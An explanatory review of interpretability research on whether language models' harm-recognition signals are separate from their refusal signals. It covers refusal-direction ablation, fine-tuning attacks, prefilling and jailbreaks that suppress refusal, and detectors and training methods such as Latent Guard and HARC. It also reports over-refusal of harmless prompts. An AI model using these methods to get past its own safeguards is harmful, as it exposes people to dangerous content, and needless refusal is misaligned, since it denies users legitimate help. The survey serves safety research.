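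*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives independent evidence that the format of an answer affects the refusal signal. It compares open questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security with multiple-choice versions, where the model has to pick a letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations aligned more strongly with the refusal direction on the open questions that the model refused than on the multiple-choice ones. The ordering was the same in Qwen3 8B, but the differences were close to zero and the model refused few questions. Removing the refusal direction made refusal less likely on the open questions but barely changed the model's probability of choosing the correct letter. The inversion task asks for a fixed word, not a letter, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model choosing between "Certainly" and "No" may be in a different state from one deciding whether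 to help someone build a bomb, so the task's results may not fully carry over to that decision.

### Training a model to comply

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals separate under training. A fine-tuning attack trains a chat model on examples in which it accepts harmful requests, until it stops refusing them. They found that this had minimal impact on the model's internal belief of harmfulness. The retrained model complied with harmful requests, but the activations for those requests at the last instruction token still fell on the harmful side. If recognising harm and refusing were one signal, the training should have erased both.

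This fits how such training works, since a model can learn to write different replies without losing what it has learned about which requests are harmful. Zhao and colleagues connect the finding to the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", the idea that a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly shapes the format of its responses. They leave open whether safety training teaches models anything deeper about harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions taken from late in pretraining, before any training as an assistant, could already steer the finished chat model in the expected way. Their effects were modest, and directions taken after the later training steered it much more effectively. So some of the harm signal seems to form before refusal training, but the later training does more than attach a refusal to it.

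The attack's effect on the refusal signal is less clear. The two abstracts mention only the harm belief, but according to the overview on the project page, the attack had minimal impact on the model's beliefs about both harmfulness and refusal. If that is right, the model stopped refusing although its refusal signal barely changed, perhaps because the training changed later steps that turn that signal into words. The model's behaviour would then no longer match either signal, and the result would not be a clean case of one signal changing while the other stays the same.

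It is also easy to read too much into the persistence of the harm signal. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may leave most of what a model represents in place, and a signal for the language or topic of a request would probably survive too. The finding shows that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them from harmless ones, but not that the retrained model uses the distinction for anything.

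Zhao and colleagues suggest one possible cause of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to accept unsafe content in one area starts to behave unsafely in many others. If the refusal signal is much the same across kinds of harm, while the harm signals are specific to each kind, then training that weakens refusal in one area would weaken it everywhere. They leave testing this to future work.

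### Latent Guard

If a model still encodes a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, that signal should help catch the failure. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on this principle, called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the model's activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. If it classifies the request as harmful, the system can cut off the response even though the model has not refused. If it classifies the request as harmless, the model should answer, even if it was initially going to refuse.

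Latent Guard was tested against Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. The test used prompts that the chat model had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks, plain harmful requests it had accepted, and harmless requests it had refused. Latent Guard was competitive overall and better in some cases. Its largest reported advantage was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

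The 75% is more relevant to the separation of the two signals than the gap between the detectors is. Llama Guard's low score shows that persuasive wording can mislead a classifier outside the model, but it isn't evidence about how Qwen2 works. Every persuasion prompt in the test had already got past Qwen2's refusal, yet three quarters of them still fell on the harmful side of its harm signal. For the remaining quarter, the persuasion seems to have affected the harm signal as well, or the signal never picked up those prompts.

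A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on harmful prompts, so accuracy on those prompts alone is not enough to judge a detector. The harmless requests that the chat model refused provide a check, and Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was particularly effective on them too. A detector based on the refusal signal would tend to get both groups wrong, because it would repeat the chat model's mistakes.

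## Do other methods and models show the same separation?

Zhao and colleagues studied activations at two token positions in three families of chat model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used the same positions and extended the comparison to 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Mishra and colleagues' test relies on models disagreeing about what to refuse. When model A refuses a request and model B answers it, a harm score read from each model's activations should be high for A and low for B if it tracks the model's own decision, but about the same for both if it tracks the request itself. They summarised this in a statistic that is 0 for a score that all models share. Latent Guard's harm score came out at 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token, compared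 with about 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal, so the split that Zhao and colleagues reported holds in many more models. The layer also matters. In the early layers, the score at the last prompt token was as independent of refusal as the score at the last instruction token, and the link with refusal appeared only from about 40% of the way through the network.

This evidence is correlational, and a signal can be independent of refusal yet hold little information beyond the prompt's wording. When harmful requests were reworded to look innocent and harmless ones to look alarming, a simple classifier that used only the prompt's words ranked harm better than Latent Guard in every model. Trained probes did better than Latent Guard, but overall no better than text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests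 wrapped in a persuasive argument, and they needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class to achieve it.

The separation also appears after further training on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers models including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B. It reports that where such training weakened refusal, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank along the refusal direction but stayed intact along the harmfulness direction.

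The evidence so far depends on reading activations at the same two tokens. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders instead and found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal in two open chat models. A more drastic method is to damage a model and see which abilities it loses.

### Removing weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, adapted the logic of lesion studies in neuroscience. They set a small number of a model's parameters, or weights, to zero and tested the damaged model on several tasks. Zeroed weights stay zero for every input and token, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose which tokens to examine.

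To find the weights that support harmful replies, they collected such replies from a jailbroken version of each model. For each weight W they then computed

score = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss, the negative log probability of the harmful reply given the request. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, which means that setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply less likely. The researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and zeroed the rest. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

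When a model refuses, researchers can't tell whether it could have produced the harmful content. Orgad and colleagues got past refusal by prefilling (writing the first words of a compliant answer into the model's reply), removing the weights that support refusal, or both. A classifier then scored the reply from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with harmful aims. With prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.55 before the damage and 0.04 after it. When the researchers also removed the refusal weights, the damaged models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, although they kept most of their performance on general benchmarks.

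Two controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and zeroing the next weights in the ranking had a smaller effect than zeroing the top ones. The weights also contributed to more than one kind of harmful output, since removing those found using only malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

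### Which capacities come apart

The researchers compared four capacities. A model can produce harmful content, refuse to, explain why a request is harmful, or detect harm by answering yes or no when asked whether a request is harmful. They looked for the weights behind each one and measured what their removal did to the others. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights removed | Harmful production (0 to 1) | Refuses harmful requests | Says "yes, harmful" to harmful requests | Says "yes, harmful" to harmless requests |
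|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | production | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | production | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | detection | 0.07 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The production scores come from prefilled replies, except in the rows without refusal weights, where the models needed no prefilling.

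Orgad and colleagues call only production and refusal doubly dissociated. Models without the production weights could no longer write usable harmful content but still refused, while models without the refusal weights rarely refused and wrote harmful content fluently. Saying that the models without production weights "still refused" slightly overstates how well refusal survived, because they also refused or apologised where they had no reason to. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%.

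Zhao and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing, whereas the double dissociation separates writing harmful content from refusing. A model could lose the ability to write malware and still refuse to write it, whether or not its refusals depend on a separate harm signal. The results for detection and explanation bear more directly on whether refusals depend on such a signal, but they are weaker.

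Detection largely survived the loss of production, although Qwen at first seemed to have lost both. When asked whether a request was harmful, the damaged Qwen model declined to answer 91% of the time, though it had never declined before. To test whether the ability was gone, the researchers began the reply with the neutral words "Based on my analysis of this request, the answer is" and let the model finish. It then identified 90% of the harmful requests. Llama identified all of them but became more prone to false alarms, calling almost a third of the harmless requests harmful. Explanations held up moderately well under the same treatment. On a five-point scale, their quality fell from 4.6 to about 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen.

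Removing the refusal weights impaired detection more. Llama labeled 39% of harmless requests harmful, while Qwen missed over a third of the harmful ones. A harsher method of removing refusal zeroed 2,600 times as many weights and left Qwen writing fluent but nonsensical explanations. For example, it attributed the harm in a request about pirating software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software".

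The last row of the table is ambiguous evidence that refusal can survive the loss of detection. Qwen without its detection weights almost never called a harmful request harmful, yet it refused 81% of them. But it also answered "no" to every harmless request, as one would expect if the damage had only stopped it from answering "yes" to this kind of question. In Llama, the researchers could not remove detection selectively. As they zeroed more weights, its detection, its answers to trivia questions and the coherence of its text all got worse together.

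The four sets of top-ranked weights hardly overlap, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of the weights in either. But removing one set often affected the other capacities too, so the small overlap only suggests that the mechanisms are separate. Refusal and production are also spread differently through the network. Zeroing refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as zeroing them everywhere, whereas no comparably short stretch of layers accounted for production.

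Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights they found are necessary for a behaviour. If they kept those weights and zeroed all the others, the model would stop working, because writing harmful text also requires the general ability to write.

### When separability appears in training

The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 3 7B, has released copies of the model from successive stages of training. This let Orgad and colleagues measure how much harmful production they could remove at each stage while losing no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

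After supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights seemed to reduce harmful output by 82%. But it also made the model refuse 96% of the time instead of 46%, and after accounting for refusal, the reduction was only 38.5%. That reduction rose to 94.1% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, and to 95.6% after reinforcement learning. So supervised fine-tuning gave the model a way to refuse, but the ability to produce harmful output became separable from general ability only in later stages.

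It isn't clear that preference training was the cause, since the later copies had also had more training. Mistral 7B Instruct had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and the corresponding reduction was about 40%, which offers some support for a link with safety training. These results don't show when the separation between recognising harm and refusing developed, because the measure compares the production of harmful content with general ability.

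Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, comes closer to that question with the same OLMo family. He compared directions before and after assistant training. The directions for moral content, taken from stories and ethics questions, had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with their earlier versions, compared with 0.155 for refusal. The model's representation of moral content thus largely predates assistant training, while its refusal direction is mostly new.

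### Harm in the middle layers, refusal near the end

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) investigated why a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Hindi or Tamil. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so in most layers each token passes through only a few of 128 small networks.

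The activations suggest that the model still detects harm in the other languages. Using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each of six languages. At layer 11 of the model's 19, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those for the five Indian languages, so the harm signal was largely the same, though stronger in English.

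The study located refusal by comparing activations from replies that refused with activations from replies that complied. The difference between them grew steadily through the network and was about six times as large in the last layer as at layer 11. It was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

That low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harm direction comes from tokens in the prompt and the refusal direction from tokens in the output, so the two might differ for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal. Adding this refusal direction also made the model refuse in at most one of five trials. The direction correlates with refusals but doesn't reliably cause them, unlike the one that Arditi and colleagues found.

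The intervention on the harm direction is more informative. When Kompella and Mahajan added it once, at layer 10, refusal words became more likely if one converted the activation at that layer straight into word probabilities. The effect faded over the following layers:

| Layer | Change in log probability of refusal words |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

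The injected signal had lost its effect by the output, and refusal was if anything slightly less likely. But adding the direction again at every token the model wrote made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size worked about 13% of the time. In this model, a harm signal can lead to refusal, but apparently only if it acts throughout the reply, which includes a written chain of thought.

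In a check on a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, late layers also produced the refusal. That model does not reason in writing before it answers, so the result about repeated injection comes only from Sarvam-30B.

Reblitz-Richardson avoided the mismatch between tokens by reading both directions at the same token, just before the reply. He compared refusal with moral judgment, meaning whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of an action, which is related to harm recognition but broader. The cosine similarity between the two directions was similarly low in both models, at 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, but removing the refusal direction affected the models differently. OLMo's accuracy in moral judgment changed by only two percentage points, while Llama's fell from 75% to about 60%, a much larger drop than removing random directions caused.

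### The same harm reading with a different threshold

Changing the setting in which a model is used can separate harm information from refusal without modifying the model. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful tasks in ordinary conversation and in a setting where they could use software tools, for example to send an email or run code.

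All eight models refused less often when they had tools and an instruction to use them. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%, and that of Gemma 4 12B, the least affected, fell from 94% to 78%. Much of the drop occurred when the models could see the tools but the prompt still asked for an answer in prose.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that information about harm carried over from conversational prompts to tool prompts. They computed a harm direction from the conversational prompts and applied it to the tool prompts. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless tool prompt, the harmful one scored higher on this direction between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on the model.

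They then compared refusal rates at equal harm readings, and defined the threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. The threshold was higher with tools. Suppose it is 2 in conversation and 5 with tools. If a request had a reading of 3 in both settings, the model would usually refuse it in conversation but act on it with tools. The difference in refusal rates between the two settings was largest for the requests with the lowest harm readings, at 43 to 98 percentage points. In five of the eight models, all the harmful requests had readings above the conversational threshold, so in conversation these models refused even the mildest ones more than half the time.

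This fits the idea that recognising harm and acting on it are separate steps, but it doesn't show two distinct directions. Rodríguez and colleagues took their readings at the last token before the reply, where the harm and refusal directions nearly coincided. Their cosine similarity was between 76% and 97% of the highest value possible given the noise in the estimates. The researchers used the harm direction in place of a refusal direction because most of the models refused nearly every harmful request in conversation, leaving too few answers to compute one. What they call a harm reading may therefore be partly a refusal reading, in which case the shifted threshold would concern how an inclination to refuse turns into a refusal.

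The study's evidence for the threshold shift is correlational, because its causal experiment measured the effect on the harm reading and not on refusal. In that experiment, ablating the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading in one setting lowered that reading more than ablating those from the other setting did. The scoring also differed between the settings, since a language model judged the conversations while a program checked whether the tested model had called the harmful tool.

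### Frontier models

Every model in these comparisons is open-weight, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, public research has largely not tested the separation in frontier models, whose activations outsiders generally cannot read. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, in their Transformer Circuits Thread, describe a "refuse and redirect" feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Such a feature links harm and refusal, but knowing when it is active doesn't settle whether one can occur without the other.

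Extrapolating from smaller models is also unreliable. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues found that the production of harmful content became easier to separate from general ability as models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. That trend is not evidence about recognition and refusal. Some developers have also since moved away from training models to give flat refusals.

| Source | Method | Models | Separation found | Type of evidence |
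|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Comparing harm scores where models disagree about refusing | 15 open models, up to 32B | Harm score at the last instruction token from each model's own refusals | Correlational |
| *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* | Sparse autoencoder features | Two open chat models | Harm features from refusal features | Causal for the effect of harm features on refusal features |
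| Orgad and colleagues | Zeroing weights | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B | Harmful production from refusal, in both directions; detection and explanation from production, less cleanly | Causal |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Ablating the refusal direction | OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Moral judgment from refusal in OLMo, but not in Llama | Causal |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Comparing directions by layer; steering | Sarvam-30B, with a partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harm signal in the middle layers from refusal signal in the late layers | Correlational for the low cosine; causal for the effect of the harm direction |
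| Rodríguez and colleagues | Comparing refusal at equal harm readings, with and without tools | Eight open models, 8B to 70B | Harm information from the threshold for refusing | Correlational |

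## Does refusal still depend on the harm signal?

A smoke detector and the sprinklers it triggers are separable but not independent. Someone can shut the sprinkler valve without affecting the detector, or open the sprinklers when there is no smoke. But ordinarily the sprinklers run only when the detector detects smoke.

Harm and refusal signals could have the same relation. In the earlier toy model, where the refusal score was r = h − 2, setting r to 0 left the harm score h at 4, but any change to h also changed r. Most of the evidence so far is for separability. Zhao and colleagues' retrained model, which answered harmful requests but still placed them on the harmful side, resembles a detector that keeps working after someone shuts the valve. This result doesn't show what triggered the refusals before the retraining. Full independence is not very likely, because adding the harmfulness direction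 makes models refuse harmless requests.

### What a cosine of 0.1 means

Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. To judge whether this means the two are unrelated, we need to know what cosine two unrelated directions would have.

Take two random directions of length 1 in a space of d dimensions, and rotate the space until the first lies along the first axis. Rotation doesn't change the angle between them, so their cosine is now just the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1, and no entry tends to be larger than the others, so each square averages 1/d. Therefore

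typical size of the cosine = 1/√d

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this formula to a space of 384 dimensions and gets about 0.051. An activation in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries, so the formula gives 1/64, or about 0.016.

Cosines between random directions are as often negative as positive, and more than 99.7% of them fall within three times the typical size, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). In 4,096 dimensions, that range is about −0.047 to 0.047, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but well above what chance would produce. At 0.1, the refusal and harmfulness directions are about 84 degrees apart, and moving an activation one unit along the refusal direction also moves it a tenth of a unit along the harmfulness direction.

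*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random groups of directions in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions and found an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between them. An angle of 84 degrees therefore doesn't show that training has pushed the harm and refusal directions apart.

The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, which may not be true of real models. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compared input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, and found that in almost all models their cosines were mostly positive. If activations in the middle layers bunch together similarly, two unrelated directions could have a cosine well above 0.016. This affects differences in means less, because the subtraction cancels whatever both groups of prompts share. Still,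 a fairer baseline would be a cosine measured in the same model, such as the one between the harmfulness direction and a direction for the language or length of a request.

### Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other

Even a cosine of 0 would not show that refusal is independent of the harm signal, because a model can copy a signal from one direction to another. Suppose that at the last instruction token the average activation is (4, 0) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Attention then copies the first entry into the second at the last prompt token, which gives (0, 4) and (0, 1). The model refuses if that second entry is above 2.

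The difference in means is (3, 0) at the first token and (0, 3) at the second, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are perpendicular. They are also separable, since erasing the second entry at the last prompt token stops the refusal but leaves the harm reading at 4. Refusal in this model still depends entirely on the harm signal, because erasing the first entry at the last instruction token leaves attention with nothing to copy, which also stops the refusal.

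*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves more generally that the amounts of two concepts can be statistically dependent even when the concepts' directions are perpendicular. For example, if points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the axes are perpendicular, but a point whose first coordinate is close to 1 must have a second coordinate close to 0.

Similarly, ablating one of two perpendicular directions cannot change an activation's projection onto the other at that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues note that researchers therefore often treat perpendicularity as a sign of causal independence, but their own ablations showed that the projection can still change in later layers.

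The cosine between the harm and refusal directions also depends on where researchers extract them, so the two signals can look separate or closely linked within the same model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions Chua and colleagues extracted from prompts had a low cosine through most of the network. A second pair, computed from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, had a cosine of 0.42 at layer 12 and 0.69 at layer 27. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 0.45 and 0.27.

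### Harmful requests in plain words and harmless ones in alarming words

To find out what refusal depends on, researchers have to vary harm while holding other things fixed, especially alarming vocabulary, which is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) is an independent researcher's study of mostly small open models. It is mainly about a jailbreak, but its controls include a test of this kind.

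Kwon sorted public prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded harmful. A harmful prompt counted as "scary" if it contained a word from a list fixed in advance, which covered categories such as violence, drugs and fraud. A harmful prompt without these words might ask for help with insider trading. The harmless but scary prompts came from XSTest, a test set of questions such as how to kill a Python process. Kwon tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 prompts from each group. A probe at the last prompt token gives a harm score from 0 to 1.

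| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, scary | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, scary | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

Harmful prompts without scary words got the same refusal rate and the same harm score as those with them. But Qwen refused every prompt in both groups, which weakens the evidence because scary words could not have raised the rate any further. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less, and found that scary words affected refusal slightly while harm affected it much more. The model refused 66% of harmful prompts with scary words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and only 12% of harmless prompts with them.

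In Qwen, the gap between 59% and 8% suggests that wording has a sizeable effect on harmless requests. Kwon treats the gap as an upper bound on that effect, because XSTest and Alpaca differ in style as well as vocabulary. The same problem affects the most important comparison, since all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones did. A model that had learned to refuse AdvBench's style of request would produce much the same table. The probe was sensitive to that style, averaging 0.97 on AdvBench prompts but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts from XSTest.

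The third row also shows that refusal can occur without a high harm reading. In a separate check, only 12% of XSTest's safe prompts scored above 0.5 on the probe, yet the model refused 59% of the scary harmless group, so most of the prompts it refused in that group must have scored as harmless. Kwon took the harm reading at the last prompt token, where activations cluster by refusal, so a harm signal can be present even there.

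### How over-refusal produced a "separate feature"

Before running this test, Kwon had drawn a different conclusion from an analysis of XSTest. A direction for harmful content and a direction for refusing had a cosine of about 0.1 in the deep layers, which Kwon took to mean that "refusal reads a genuinely separate feature from harm". Kwon later withdrew the claim.

In a small example of what went wrong, each prompt has two numbers, one for harm and one for how alarming it sounds. There are 100 unsafe prompts at (2, 2), 50 safe but alarming ones at (0, 4) and 50 safe, mild ones at (0, 0). The safe prompts average (0, 2), so the harm direction is (2, 2) − (0, 2) = (2, 0).

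If the model refuses only the unsafe prompts, subtracting the answered average from the refused average also gives (2, 0), and the cosine is 1. Now suppose it refuses the 50 alarming safe prompts too. The refused prompts average about (1.33, 2.67) and the answered ones (0, 0), so the refusal direction is about (1.33, 2.67) and the cosine drops to 0.45. The model still refuses every unsafe prompt, but the over-refusals have added alarming wording to the refusal direction.

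XSTest is prone to this error because its safe prompts are written to sound dangerous, so harm and refusal differ there mostly when the model refuses safe prompts. With the four balanced groups, Kwon found that the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.34 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for alarming wording in the middle layers. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536 entries, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.026 in magnitude. Refusal is therefore closer to harm than to wording, but 0.34 is still far below the cosine of 1 that a shared direction would give.

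The figure that Kwon withdrew resembles Zhao and colleagues' figure for Llama 2, but the two come from different models and prompts, so Zhao and colleagues' figure doesn't necessarily contain the same error. Chua and colleagues avoided the error by sorting their prompts by harm rather than by whether the model refused. Still, the withdrawn figure shows that the mix of prompts can produce a cosine of 0.1.

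### Searching for the decision to refuse

If refusal has its own feature, that feature should be easiest to find when every request is harmful and the model refuses only some of them. Kwon set up this case by weakening the study's jailbreak, and Qwen2.5-1.5B then refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29.

The harm score still predicted which prompts the model refused. When one refused and one answered prompt were paired at random, the refused prompt had the higher score 63% of the time at layer 12 and 72% at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance. Prompt length and the number of scary words barely predicted refusal. So the strength of the harm signal seems to matter even among harmful requests, although the sample was only 70 prompts, which also differed in topic and severity.

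Kwon then subtracted the average activation for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.06 with the harm direction, but it ranked 65% of the pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the harm direction on the same activations. Searching all layers and four token positions raised the best result to 73%. Steering along the new direction under the full-strength jailbreak restored refusal in at most 7% of cases.

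A full linear probe, trained on all the entries of the activation, reached about 85%. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions and that there is no single refusal direction to find. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because a linear probe also projects the activation onto one line by taking a weighted sum of its entries. It shows only that the difference in means, which ignores how activations vary within each group, was less accurate. Kwon's better evidence is that the probe reached only 74% with three of the main dimensions of variation and needed about 30 to reach 84%. Even so, 70 prompts are few for a probe with 1,536 weights, and the estimated gain over the best single direction is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 33 percentage points.

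The full probe did better than the best single difference-in-means direction in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but in SmolLM2 the single direction did slightly better, at 83% against 81%.

This search weakens the case for a standalone refusal feature, but it doesn't show that refusal depends only on the harm signal. The full probe reached 85%, well above anything the harm direction achieved, so the activations contain something else that predicts the decision. Since a jailbreak created the split, part of that may be how strongly the jailbreak affected each prompt.

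### Whether raising the harm signal leads to refusal

Kwon also tried to restore refusals under the full-strength jailbreak, which leaves the request unchanged but gets Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer nearly every harmful prompt. Adding the harm direction while the model processed its reply raised the refusal rate to 48%. Adding random directions of the same size, perpendicular to the harm direction, raised it to 14% on average. The harm direction therefore had an effect of its own, but part of the recovery came from disturbing the model.

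Another of Kwon's controls shows how large that disturbance can be. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but so did replacing it with the average for harmless prompts. Either replacement broke the jailbreak, so the first result does not demonstrate that harm causes refusal.

The link between the harm signal and refusal also varies in strength between models. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) increased harm recognition on ambiguous prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B refused in over 93% of the cases where they interpreted the prompt as harmful, whereas Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered with a warning. In Sarvam-30B, a harm signal injected at a single layer faded before it reached the output. A model can therefore have a strong harm signal that is only weakly connected to refusal.

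### Training the two signals to move together

If jailbreaks exploit a weak connection between a model's harmfulness judgment and its refusal, strengthening that connection should make them less effective. Chua and colleagues based their training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), on this idea.

In Llama 3.1 8B, different kinds of successful jailbreaks affected different signals. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. Prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal and left the refusal signal active, yet the model still answered, so activity along the refusal direction in the prompt does not guarantee a refusal. While the model wrote its replies to the persona and reworded prompts, both signals became strong again, apparently too late to change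 the reply.

HARC trains a small set of added weights so that both signals are high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last prompt token and the refusal direction. The quantities that training reduces are

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

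harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

For a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, mostly because the refusal signal is weak. The loss reaches 0 once both cosines are at least 0.5. A matching loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the harm signal may appear even if the prompt hid it. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

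After training, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was much higher in the trained layers and the layers after them. Chua and colleagues compared training with this coupling to the same refusal training without it. A language model scored the replies to three kinds of jailbreak from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), and the table shows the average scores.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak score | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
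|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.49 | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusals only | 0.18 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusals, harmless replies preserved | 0.23 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full HARC | 0.12 | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | refusals only | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | refusals, harmless replies preserved | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | full HARC | 0.17 | 2.6% |

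Training on refusals alone made the models refuse more of everything. Adding the coupling terms reduced both over-refusal and compliance with jailbreaks, as one would expect if refusal had come to follow harm more closely. This also suggests that the original connection was weak, since strengthening an already strong one would have achieved little.

However, the method's name implies somewhat more than its loss enforces. The loss adds a harm term and a refusal term, each using only its own signal, so a model could satisfy both without using its harm signal to decide whether to refuse. The signals rise together because the same labelled prompts train both. Chua and colleagues tested the prompt and reply losses separately, but each version still trained both directions. A version that trained only the refusal direction would show whether the harm term contributes anything.

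HARC also works less well where the model has little harm signal to begin with. Requests disguised as code still scored 0.29 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues say the method strengthens an existing signal but doesn't create one, and that the loss barely affects activations perpendicular to the two directions. The second claim doesn't fit the loss as written, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data didn't include the disguised requests used in the test.

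The method also reduced compliance in models with about 70 billion parameters, from 0.62 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1 70B across four kinds of jailbreak. But over-refusal in that model rose slightly instead of falling, from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest. Further training on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the connection and return the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to its original behaviour.

### Separable, but not independent

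Harm judgment and refusal are separate stages of a process, and the first normally feeds the second. They have different directions in many models, and researchers can alter refusal while much of the harm signal remains. But refusal is not independent of the harm signal. Even among harmful requests, models refuse more often when the harm signal is stronger, and adding the harm direction produces refusals that adding random directions mostly doesn't.

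Refusal depends only loosely on the harm signal. Jailbroken and retrained models can comply despite a high harm reading, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused many harmless prompts even though its activations for them fell on the harmless side. Alarming wording seems to provide a second route to refusal. How much each route contributes probably depends on the model and its training, and the most direct comparison of the two comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

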